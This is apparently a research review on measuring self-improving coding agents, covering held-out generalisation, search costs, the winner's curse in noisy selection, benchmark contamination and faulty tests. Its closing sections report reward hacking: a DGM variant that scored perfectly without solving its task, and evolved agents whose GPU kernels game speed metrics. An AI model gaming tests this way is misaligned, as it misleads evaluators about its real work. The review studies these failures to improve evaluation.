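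Edits that help separately can also interfere with each other. HyperAgents' banking agent for mini-SWE-agent contains a better tool interface and new instructions for handling customers. The starting agent scored 27.4%. The interface alone raised this to 34.4% and the instructions alone to 32.0%, but together they reached only 32.6%. A search that tests only the finished agent would count the combination as a success and would not show that the interface alone does at least as well.

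The held-out results are more encouraging than those of Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Ten of the sixteen agents improved on held-out tasks, and the average change was 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 on all tasks. AHE gained 8.1 points on 20 held-out terminal tasks with mini-SWE-agent, although nearly the same procedure had gained nothing on 34 tasks in the July study. The newer search ran for 20 rounds instead of five, which may have helped. But the standard error of the 8.1-point gain is about five points before accounting for the small sample of tasks, so both results are compatible with a true gain of a few points.

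On other benchmarks, the average gain in reliability disappeared. *Beneath the Surface* tested the banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, and the terminal agents on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in real repositories. The sixteen changes in reliability range from −2.3 to +3.1 points and average −0.1. All four mini-SWE-agent versions tested on τ²-bench improved, and all four tested on DeepSWE got worse.

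Coverage fell for seven of the eight agents on τ²-bench, but by no more than one point, and the starting agents already covered over 96% of the tasks. On DeepSWE, coverage rose for seven of the eight, by up to 8.0 points. An agent that covers more tasks without succeeding more often has become less consistent, and the added coverage is useful only to someone who can check several attempts. The four agents in each group are compared with the same starting agent, so one unlucky set of attempts by that agent would make all four look better.

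The gain that DGM's agent made on SWE-bench transferred much better to Polyglot, but DGM started from a crude base agent. Codex and mini-SWE-agent already have what any competent scaffold needs, and what evolution adds to them seems to improve performance mostly on the benchmark used to evolve them.

### How many tasks it takes to recover the cost

A search has a fixed cost, and the resulting agent then has a cost per attempt. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, used these costs to calculate when an automatically designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer than a human-designed one. In ADAS-style searches on four sets of questions, the automatically designed agent broke even after about 15,000 questions on two sets and never broke even on the other two.

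The costs in *Beneath the Surface* allow the same calculation for evolved agents. Let $C$ be the cost of the search, $c_0$ and $c_1$ the cost per attempt before and after, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the success rates. The starting agent would pay $c_0\,p_1/p_0$ for as many successes as the evolved agent gets from one attempt on average, so the search has paid for itself after

$$n=\frac{C}{c_0\,\dfrac{p_1}{p_0}-c_1}$$

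tasks. If the denominator is negative, it never does. For AHE with mini-SWE-agent on Terminal-Bench 2, the search cost $853, the cost per attempt fell from $0.774 to $0.639, and the success rate rose from 65.9% to 70.2%. The break-even point is about 4,600 tasks. For the same method and scaffold on the banking tasks, where attempts became more expensive, it is about 30,000.

Of the eleven agents whose reliability rose, three never break even, because their cost per attempt grew faster than their success rate. The other eight break even after 4,600 to 61,000 tasks. These figures are based on gains on all tasks, including those that guided the search, so agents that gained less on held-out tasks would actually break even later.

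The calculation values each success at only what it costs to get one from the starting agent, which is between one and four dollars here. That is too low if the list of tasks is fixed and every failure leaves work for a person. Suppose each extra solved banking task saves $20. AHE's agent solves 5.4 more tasks per hundred, which is worth $1.08 per attempt, and costs 11 cents more per attempt to run. Its $1,235 search would then pay for itself after about 1,300 tasks.

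Evolution compares better with repeated sampling, because sampling multiplies the cost of running each task. On Terminal-Bench 2, five attempts with the starting mini-SWE-agent cost $3.87 per task, and one attempt with AHE's evolved agent costs $0.64. This saving covers the cost of the search after about 260 tasks. In the July study, sampling without test results gained 4.1 points, about the same as the 4.4 points that AHE's agent gained in the November study. If these figures held for the same tasks and model, evolution would be the cheaper way to get that gain for anyone with more than a few hundred tasks of one kind. The saving disappears if the evolved scaffold does not work on those tasks, as happened in the July held-out test.

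When a reliable check exists, evolution can also be combined with repeated attempts. AHE's evolved banking agent solves 56.7% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, while the starting agent solves 54.6% in eight. That saves $2.67 per task, which would repay the search after about 460 tasks. But a bank can't try a customer's request eight times and keep the best outcome, so this calculation applies far better to software with good tests than to customer service.

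### Picking parents and rejecting edits

*Beneath the Surface* also tests two decisions that every search has to make, the first of which is which agent to modify next. For each benchmark and scaffold, the same procedure produced three children from each of the four evolved agents. The best parent was the one whose children improved on it most, on average, on held-out tasks. Picking at random would find that parent 25% of the time. The selection rules of HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA, which rely on current scores, found it 17.5% and 8.8% of the time on the two sets of banking agents, and 59.5% and 55.7% of the time on the terminal agents.

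In all four sets of parents, the parent with the highest held-out score was not the one whose children improved most. A current score can therefore be a worse guide than chance, but with only four sets, this result would happen by chance about a third of the time. It is even more likely here because the measure subtracts the parent's own score, so a parent that scored high by luck looks harder to improve. The largest improvement is also not quite the right target for a search, since a strong parent can produce the best child with a smaller improvement.

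The other decision is which edits to keep. Evolved agents fail some tasks that earlier versions solved, but a rule that rejects versions with too many such losses can fail to keep the best one. Wang, Wang and colleagues applied such a rule retrospectively to sixteen sets of four versions, with the starting agent included in each set. A new version had to beat the current one on average, and its losses on individual tasks, averaged over all tasks, could not exceed five points. This rule kept the best version, as judged on separate tasks, in only six sets, compared with fifteen under the original rules.

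The original rules achieved this mostly by keeping all four versions, which they did in thirteen of the fifteen successes. The stricter rule kept 23 of the 64 versions and did no better than chance, since 23 picked at random would also have included the best version about six times. It probably did so poorly because it judged each version from two attempts at about 20 tasks. This result supports keeping an archive when tests are too noisy to identify the best version.

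*Beneath the Surface* also combines several remedies in a revised method, AGE. When scores tie, AGE selects parents that have lost fewer tasks and children that cost less, and it instructs the model to preserve behaviour that already works. It raised reliability by 3.5 to 7.9 points in the four settings, more than any of the earlier methods, and lost one to five tasks. Its designers had already studied runs on these benchmarks, so new benchmarks would be a better test.

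### When the kind of task changes

The losses are far larger when a search moves to a different kind of work. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) evolved mini-SWE-agent on 50 SWE-bench tasks and then continued on SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a bug instead of fixing it. After five more rounds, the two methods had lost 98% and 100% of their SWE-bench score. Continuing instead on FeatureBench, which asks for new features, was less harmful because that work also involves changing source code, but one method still fell from 94% to 32% on SWE-bench.

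The model could still fix bugs, since its weights never changed, but the evolved scaffold now required the wrong kind of answer. On SWT-Bench, the scaffold had gained a check that a submission contains only tests, which is useful there but makes a bug fix fail. Checks and requirements of this kind accounted for 87% of the tasks that went from solved to failed. Such damage is easy to undo if the earlier scaffold is still in an archive and there is a way to determine which scaffold a task needs.

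A single bug may cause a sudden collapse in performance. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an evolving agent that failed nearly every task after one update broke the format of its messages to the model. The final, repaired version solved 38 more of the 80 training tasks than the broken version and failed only one that the broken version had solved.

Task order can also affect the gains, at least for agents that learn by writing notes to themselves. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied web-browsing agents that add lessons to a memory after each task. A method called ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points in the benchmark's default order but lowered it by 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, so early lessons came mostly from successes.

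The original gain was uncertain, because three runs gave a p-value of 0.23. The loss is larger. Agents stored advice that they could not follow, such as using a programming interface when they had only a browser, and retrieved it in later tasks, which may explain the loss. Giving the note-writing model the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the lost performance. Task order matters less for coding agents such as DGM's, which return to a fixed set of tasks, but a scaffold that accumulates written advice could fail in the same way.

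## How choosing the best noisy score inflates reported gains

Every search described so far except ELITE picks agents by their scores on a limited number of tasks. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its ability, even if each measurement is unbiased. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

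In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculated how much reported gains should be inflated when a system keeps whichever version scores better, then measured the inflation in hundreds of runs. Their systems rewrite a language model's instructions rather than an agent's code, so their figures are only a rough guide to coding agents.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

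Suppose that a search produces $K$ candidates from its current agent and tests them all on the same tasks. Candidate $k$ has a true effect $\Delta_k$, the number of points by which it would beat the current agent over all tasks of that kind. Hu and Tang write its measured effect as

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k$$

The true effects vary between candidates with a standard deviation of $s$. The error $c$ is the same for every candidate, because they are all compared with the same score of the current agent. If that agent scored too low by chance, every candidate looks better than it is. The error $\eta_k$ is specific to candidate $k$ and has a standard deviation of $e$. It arises because the chosen tasks happen to suit some candidates more than others. The true effects and both errors are normally distributed.

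The shared error can't change which candidate wins, since it adds the same amount to each. A candidate's lead over the average therefore consists of a true difference and its individual error. On average, the share of a measured lead that is real is

$$h=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

The best of $K$ draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's expected overstatement is therefore

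$$(1-h)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

For example, suppose four candidates with a true spread of 2 points are tested on 60 tasks. If any two of them get different results on about a tenth of the tasks, the error in each candidate's score is 2.9 points. The measured spread is then $\sqrt{2^2+2.9^2}\approx 3.5$ points, so the winner appears about 3.6 points above the candidates' average. Only 32% of that lead is real, so the winner's true ability is about 1.2 points above the average. Picking the winner is still better than picking at random.

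The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tasks, and for candidates that disagree more often.

| Tasks | Two candidates disagree on | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of tasks | 7.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 60 | 10% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 10% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 30% | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 30% | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Adding candidates increases both the winner's real lead over the average and the overstatement of that lead. With 16 candidates instead of four in the first example, the winner would appear to lead by 6.2 points but would really lead by 2.0.

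The bias grows when most edits are harmful and the search keeps only those that appear to help. If an edit lowers an agent's success rate by 3 points and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the edit will appear to help 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 1.6 points in those cases. A search that accepts many such edits can appear to make steady progress while the agent gets worse.

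Reusing the same tasks in every round partly counteracts this. An agent that won by luck keeps its inflated score, which the next candidate has to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It blocks some harmful edits but may also block real improvements. In one small experiment with 64 tasks, three runs that drew new tasks in every round accepted 33 edits, compared with 16 for three runs that reused their tasks. But the runs with new tasks had a smaller real gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3.

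### Measured inflation when models rewrite instructions

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a small Qwen model solves tasks by following a short instruction. In each round, the model is given the instruction and four of its failures, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher on the selection tasks. The tasks come from TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Hu and Tang measure the true effect on another 600 tasks from each source.

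The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite made it worse. Stronger models produced similar figures. With 16 selection tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the other rewrites was real. The formula for $h$ predicted this share with an average error of about six percentage points, and did better when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects.

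Their largest study followed a dated plan that fixed the hypotheses and design before the first run. Each run tested up to 80 rewrites over 20 rounds, about as many as DGM produced in its 80 iterations. The table shows averages over eight runs that kept any rewrite with a higher score. "Excess" is the final score on the selection tasks minus the score on the 600 held-out tasks.

| Model and task | Excess, 16 tasks | Excess, 64 tasks | Excess, 256 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
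|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. This drop in inflation was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed the threshold. Using more selection tasks also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no detectable difference to them on GSM8K. On Banking77, the scores from 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points while the model got no better at the task.

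These runs started from very poor instructions, which left room for one large, easy gain. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, got essentially all of its gain from the first rewrite. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts evolved by GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, where adding a single rule to the original prompt was enough to obtain the gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted Qwen3.5-4B from a competent instruction, which is closer to starting a search from a good coding agent.

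They also tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites a prompt based on its failures on training examples, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set used throughout the run. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of candidate instructions and then searches among them. The validation tasks serve as selection tasks.

| Method | Task | Apparent gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Apparent gain, 256 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
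|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 tasks, GEPA's gain in validation score was more than twice its real gain on TREC and six times its real gain on Banking77. Someone who runs GEPA on a small validation set therefore can't trust the improvement it shows. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this does not cast doubt on them.

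A larger validation set did not increase GEPA's real gains, because the budget stayed at 2,250 task evaluations. GEPA could collect 91 candidate prompts with 16 validation tasks, but only nine with 256. MIPROv2 chose from essentially the same instructions with either set, and the larger set nearly doubled its real gain on TREC but required 16 times as much evaluation. A small validation set can therefore be a reasonable choice for searching, as long as nobody uses it to report the result.

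### Stricter rules for keeping an edit

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting an edit. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that runs the current and new versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. The test starts with a balance of 1 and, for each counted task, bets half the balance on the new version. The balance is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version solved the task and by 0.5 if the current one did. The new version is accepted if the balance reaches 20. If it is no better than the current one, the bets are at best fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the test can stop as soon as the balance gets there.

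Shawn tried this on the prompts of small Qwen models, using a separate model to propose edits and 40 tasks to decide which to keep. When no real improvement was available, the usual keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to improve accuracy on separate tasks. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. When Shawn planted a harmful sentence in the prompt, PACE accepted only the edit that removed it.

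That planted flaw was easy to detect, since removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Hu and Tang found that strict rules do less well when the gains are smaller and arrive one at a time. They tested three alternatives to keep-if-better on 16 tasks:

- A conventional significance test at the 5% level ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on TREC with the two models, because it rejected most real improvements.
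- Choosing a winner on half of the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind, averaged over all four settings.
- A rule that estimated each edit's true effect from earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind.

The last two differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed any sign of improving complete runs. The pilot-based rule did help when Hu and Tang examined single decisions on fresh tasks. It avoided many losses by accepting 8% of the winners instead of 44%, but more than half of the edits it accepted were still harmful.

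PACE would be a very strict test for coding agents. MGM's best agent solved six more of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks than its base agent. Even if this meant six wins and no losses, the stake would reach only $1.5^6\approx 11.4$, and PACE would reject the agent. Researchers should need evidence as strong as PACE requires before they claim an improvement. A search that keeps an archive can accept agents on weaker evidence, because it can still return to a better agent after accepting a bad one.

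PACE's 5% limit also applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 80 useless edits could still accept about four. The limit assumes that the new version does not depend on earlier results from the same tasks, which is rarely true in a self-improvement search.

### What repeated use of one test set does

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that repeatedly using a held-out set can easily lead to overfitting to it. This can happen by picking a candidate that scored well by luck, but also because each score reveals something about the test.

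If 25 lists of random answers are scored on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best list will score about 60%. Someone who knows all 25 scores can do better by reversing every list that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each question. The resulting answers will score about 66% on this test and 50% on new questions. The gain comes from using the scores to find which lists happened to match more of the right answers, then combining them. A model that uses the scores of earlier agents to merge their most successful edits could overfit in much the same way.

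The possible damage depends on how much the search learns from the test. For $N$ agents fixed in advance and $n$ randomly drawn tasks, a standard bound limits how far any agent's score exceeds its true success rate. With 95% probability, the excess is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 80 agents and 200 tasks, the bound is 14 percentage points. If each new agent depends on earlier yes-or-no decisions, $N$ must count every agent the search could have produced under any sequence of decisions. After 80 decisions, that could be $2^{80}$ agents, which raises the bound to 38 points. Exact scores and logs of failed tasks contain more information than yes-or-no decisions.

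Dwork and colleagues therefore limit what each use of the test reveals. One of their methods uses differential privacy, which adds enough noise to an answer that no single test item affects it much. Another counts the possible outcomes, as in the calculation above. In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied this idea to machine-learning competitions. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it is clearly better than the previous best, so competitors learn nothing from tiny changes.

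These bounds describe the worst case, and Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point to evidence that reusing a test in practice often causes less overfitting. Their own experiments support this. A model edited a program that classifies types of forest, and selection rules modelled on those of SICA and DGM chose which versions to keep, reusing a test of 2,000 examples. Nearly a fifth of the versions that each rule promoted were no better than the ones they replaced. Yet the final gains, 6.4 points for the SICA-style rule and 3.9 for the DGM-style rule, were overstated by only about 0.3 and 0.1 points. If the test is large enough, a search can accept many useless edits and still measure its total gain accurately.

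Sun and colleagues also propose a rule, REUSE, that limits the chance of even one false promotion across a run. It reveals to the search only which version was promoted, and it requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. In their experiment, REUSE made no false promotions and gained as much as the best of the other rules.

Coding benchmarks are probably too small for this guarantee to be practical. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, each round tests one new agent, and the new and current agents get different results on 20% of tasks. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an edit would have to raise the success rate by about ten percentage points to pass in the first round, and by about 17 in the tenth round after two promotions. The guarantee also rules out using these tasks to diagnose failures, as DGM does. AIDE²'s private grading only partly meets this condition, because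 it hides the scores from the research agents but shows the average score to the meta agent that rewrites those agents.

### Measuring the final gain

Correcting the reported gain is much easier than making every decision reliable. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 tasks not used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a search with 16 selection tasks uses to compare its candidates. The scores on the selection tasks had overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and using fresh tasks removed this bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average true gain in these runs.

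An estimate from too few fresh tasks can be less accurate than the original score. For searches with 256 selection tasks, the original scores were only 1.8 points too high on average and had a typical error of 4.7 points. The estimate from 64 fresh tasks had no bias, but its typical error was 6.7 points. A search that selects on 200 tasks therefore needs a held-out set of similar size. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred tasks.

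*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a method that makes better use of a limited number of fresh tasks. SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of candidates from a finished search and repeatedly splits the fresh tasks in two. It uses one half to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the weighted result. It then averages the results over ten splits to get the estimate and uses a resampling method to calculate the confidence interval.

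On mathematics and law questions with eleven language models, the best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. But this comparison favours SIREN because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule. In these experiments, a candidate that scored ten points higher than another received only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. Part of the apparent bias is therefore the best candidate's real advantage over the others. For someone who will use only one agent, testing that agent on fresh tasks is a more direct way to measure its performance.

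Another check is to measure how large a gain appears when nothing has changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of language models that train on their own answers. They ran Qwen3-8B without this training twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, using a setting that should make its answers repeatable. On the second run, the model solved six problems it had previously failed and failed nine it had previously solved. Sending requests to the server one at a time removed three-quarters of these changes, so most of them came from the way the server processes several requests together.

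Repeated attempts did not eliminate the noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues gave the untrained model 128 attempts at each of a set of harder problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they repeated the test, the same model solved seven of those 25 at least once. A common measure would have counted these seven as new abilities. The researchers propose evaluating the unchanged model many times and accepting a difference only if it is larger than the variation among those repeats.

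The experiment concerns changes to a model's weights, but the same control would work for scaffolds. A researcher could run 80 unchanged copies of the base agent on a 60-task benchmark and pick the highest score. If two runs of the same agent disagree on 20% of tasks, that score would be about ten points above the average. The best of 80 new agents has to beat it before its own score on those tasks is evidence of any improvement.

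### Agents chosen on 50 to 200 tasks

Coding agents differ from Hu and Tang's instruction-following models in two ways that have opposite effects on the bias. They take many steps per task and often sample their output at random, so their results vary more from run to run, which Hu and Tang expect to make the winner's curse worse. But true ability also varies far more among the agents in an archive than among four rewrites of one instruction. A crude agent and one with a good file editor may be 20 points apart, and a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

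To estimate the combined effect roughly, suppose 20 agents attempt the same 50 tasks, their true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, and any two of them disagree on 30% of tasks. The formula then estimates that the best agent's score exceeds its true success rate by about six points. With 200 tasks, the excess is less than two points. The inputs are guesses, but these estimates suggest that luck could explain most of the seven-point drop when DGM's best Polyglot agent moved from 50 tasks to the full set, but only a small part of DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

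The smaller gains reported in 2026 are more vulnerable to this inflation. When a search starts from a strong agent, its candidates differ less in true ability, so luck accounts for more of the winner's lead. Hu and Tang's final scores were 5 to 12 points too high with 64 tasks, a range that includes MGM's ten-point gain on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

A held-out test of DGM's base agent and best agent, on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the search didn't use, would have cost about $3,500, a sixth of the cost of the search. It would have measured the gain with a standard error of about 3.7 points and shown how much of the gain depended on the three projects used for selection.

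## Contaminated benchmarks and gamed metrics

Testing an agent on fresh tasks corrects for lucky selection, but not if the model was trained on the answers. A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its problems or solutions were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because its issues and fixes come from public GitHub repositories, which many companies use as training data. Fresh tasks also help little against an agent that games the metric.

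### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published evidence that leading models had seen parts of the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns to vary its approach. Each model reproduced the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to recite the issue and the complete fix, including line numbers. OpenAI gives examples but no count of affected tasks, so the extent of the contamination is unknown.

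The three examples OpenAI published of models reciting fixes come from Django and Astropy, the projects that supplied 175 of the 200 tasks in DGM's SWE-bench run. OpenAI did not test the older model that DGM used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). But Zhang and colleagues, who developed DGM, think that SWE-bench is probably in models' training data and that Polyglot is less likely to be.

Faulty tests make such memories more useful. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, or checked for features that weren't in the issue. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from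 a later version of Django. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which must have solved at least 50 of the faulty tasks. It may have solved some of these through skill, since a good programmer can often guess the expected name from neighbouring code.

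Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's lead over other models, according to *Section 6*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the report published with it). In the check described on the summary's *SWE-bench* page, a Claude-based auditor estimates how likely each patch is to be memorised, and a problem flagged for any model is dropped for all of them. Mythos Preview kept its lead however strict the filter was. But the auditor checks mainly for copied code and comments, so it could easily miss cases where a model has memorised only a parameter name.

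The benchmark's maintainers still defend it. Ofir Press, one of its creators, wrote on Hacker News in April that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but that anyone below that score still had room to improve. In June, Press (2026) rejected the claim that public data makes such benchmarks invalid, arguing that models score close to zero when a benchmark first appears. This argument is fair for early models, which had access to much of the same public code and still failed, but much weaker for later models, some of which can recite the fixes. The SWE-bench website still lists the Verified set, while Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

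OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and found less contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This complicates ELITE's result. If its 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro were typical, about 18 were broken, yet the final agent failed only about nine, so it must have passed at least half of the broken ones. Those passes may be harmless where the tests are too strict and the agent guessed well, but some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

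### Whether contamination cancels out of a gain

The base agent and the evolved agent normally use the same model, so both have access to the same memorised benchmark data. If one scaffold makes better use of that data than the other, contamination raises their scores by different amounts and distorts the measured gain.

Suppose the model remembers the solutions to a share $m$ of the tasks. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the base and evolved agents' success rates on those tasks, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ their success rates on the rest. The measured gain is then

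$$(1-m)(q_1-q_0)+m(r_1-r_0)$$

If the model solves every memorised task with either scaffold, the second term is zero, and contamination makes the measured gain smaller than the gain on new tasks. But a model that has memorised a fix still has to put it into the right file without breaking anything else. DGM's base agent could only overwrite whole files, so it may have failed on many tasks whose fixes the model had memorised. A better editing tool would let the agent solve those tasks.

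An invented example shows how much contamination could inflate the measured gain. Suppose the model has memorised half of the tasks. The base agent solves 30% of those and 10% of the others, for an overall score of 20%, matching DGM's actual starting score. The evolved agent solves 75% and 25%, for an overall score of 50%, matching DGM's actual final score. The measured gain is 30 points, but the gain on unseen tasks is only 15.

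Extra attempts can have a similar effect. If a model reproduces a memorised fix in 30% of its attempts, a set of three attempts will include that fix about 66% of the time. The agent then has to pick the right patch, which is easier if the project's existing tests reject some of the others.

A search could also select for changes that directly prompt the model to recall code it has memorised. For example, an instruction to use the names found in later releases of a project would help with tasks like the one that needs `edit_only`, but not with a new bug, because no later release exists yet. None of the six changes behind DGM's best agent does this, so the worry there is only that they help the model make better use of what it has memorised.

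DGM's agent gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, with a different model and exercises unrelated to the GitHub issues. This is the best evidence that it learned more than how to retrieve fixes. But Polyglot's exercises are also public, and the result can't show how much of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench depended on memory. Measuring that would require running the original and rewritten agents on issues filed and fixed after the model's training ended.

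Contamination does not cancel out in two kinds of comparison. One is between agents with different models, such as DGM's base agent at 20.0% and MGM's at 68.3%. The other is any comparison in which the search can import scaffolds built for the benchmark, as it can in the full version of *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Wang, Zhu and colleagues turned off the import component so that any improvement would have to come from feedback on the agent's own attempts.

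### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

Faults in a benchmark can also mislead a search guided by its own failures. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine tasks relied on something outside the benchmark, such as a download, that had since changed. Eight did not allow enough time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach. The remaining tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. One task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different system.

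*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Comparisons between two agents on version 2.0 are therefore usually sound unless their scores are close.

The repairs matter more for comparisons across versions. A 12-point rise with no change to the agent is nearly three times the largest gain across all terminal tasks, 4.4 points, among the sixteen evolved agents in *Beneath the Surface*. Anyone who tested a base agent on version 2.0 and its descendant on version 2.1 could mistake the effect of the repairs for self-improvement.

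Searching on version 2.0 also produces misleading evidence about what to change. If a task fails because a download has moved or the time limit is too short, the log looks like any other failure, and the meta agent may write a workaround. That workaround can raise the score on version 2.0 but be useless once the task is fixed. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the repaired tasks had gone into work that proved solvable in version 2.1. A meta agent reading those logs would be looking for weaknesses the agent may not have had.

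### Gamed scores

Even when a benchmark is sound, passing its tests is only a proxy for useful work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that pass the tests. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. These agents weren't necessarily gaming the tests, but their patches could pass and still fall well short of what maintainers want. Selecting agents by test score alone does nothing to discourage such patches.

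A clear case of gaming occurred in a side experiment where Zhang and colleagues used DGM to reduce a model's false claims of having used tools. One version earned a perfect score without solving the problem, while a version that had partly solved it scored lower.

AIDE², the system that evolves research agents, appears to show the opposite. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. The selection tasks included nothing of this kind. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster and saw how fast they ran in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then inserted the kernels into programs that train three neural networks (a language model and two image models) and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

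The evaluation covered 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a training program, and averaged results over three runs. A pair counted as reward hacking (gaming the metric) if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but, in training, either crashed or lost over half of its speed-up.

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
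| Step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Step 85 (final) | 32% | 12 |
| Weco's own agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is a little over two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. It happened in two steps, the first about 1.4 standard errors and the second about 0.7, and neither is convincing alone. The final agent leads Weco's own agent by only three pairs, which could easily be chance.

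All the agents faced the same 38 pairs, so comparing the agents pair by pair would be more informative. If nine pairs went from hacked to clean and none went the other way, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If 14 improved and five got worse, the probability would be about 6%. The pairs also overlap, because one kernel can appear in more than one training program, so they provide less evidence than 38 independent pairs would. The decline between the first and last agents is probably real, but a steady downward trend is much less certain. All the evolved agents also come from a single run.

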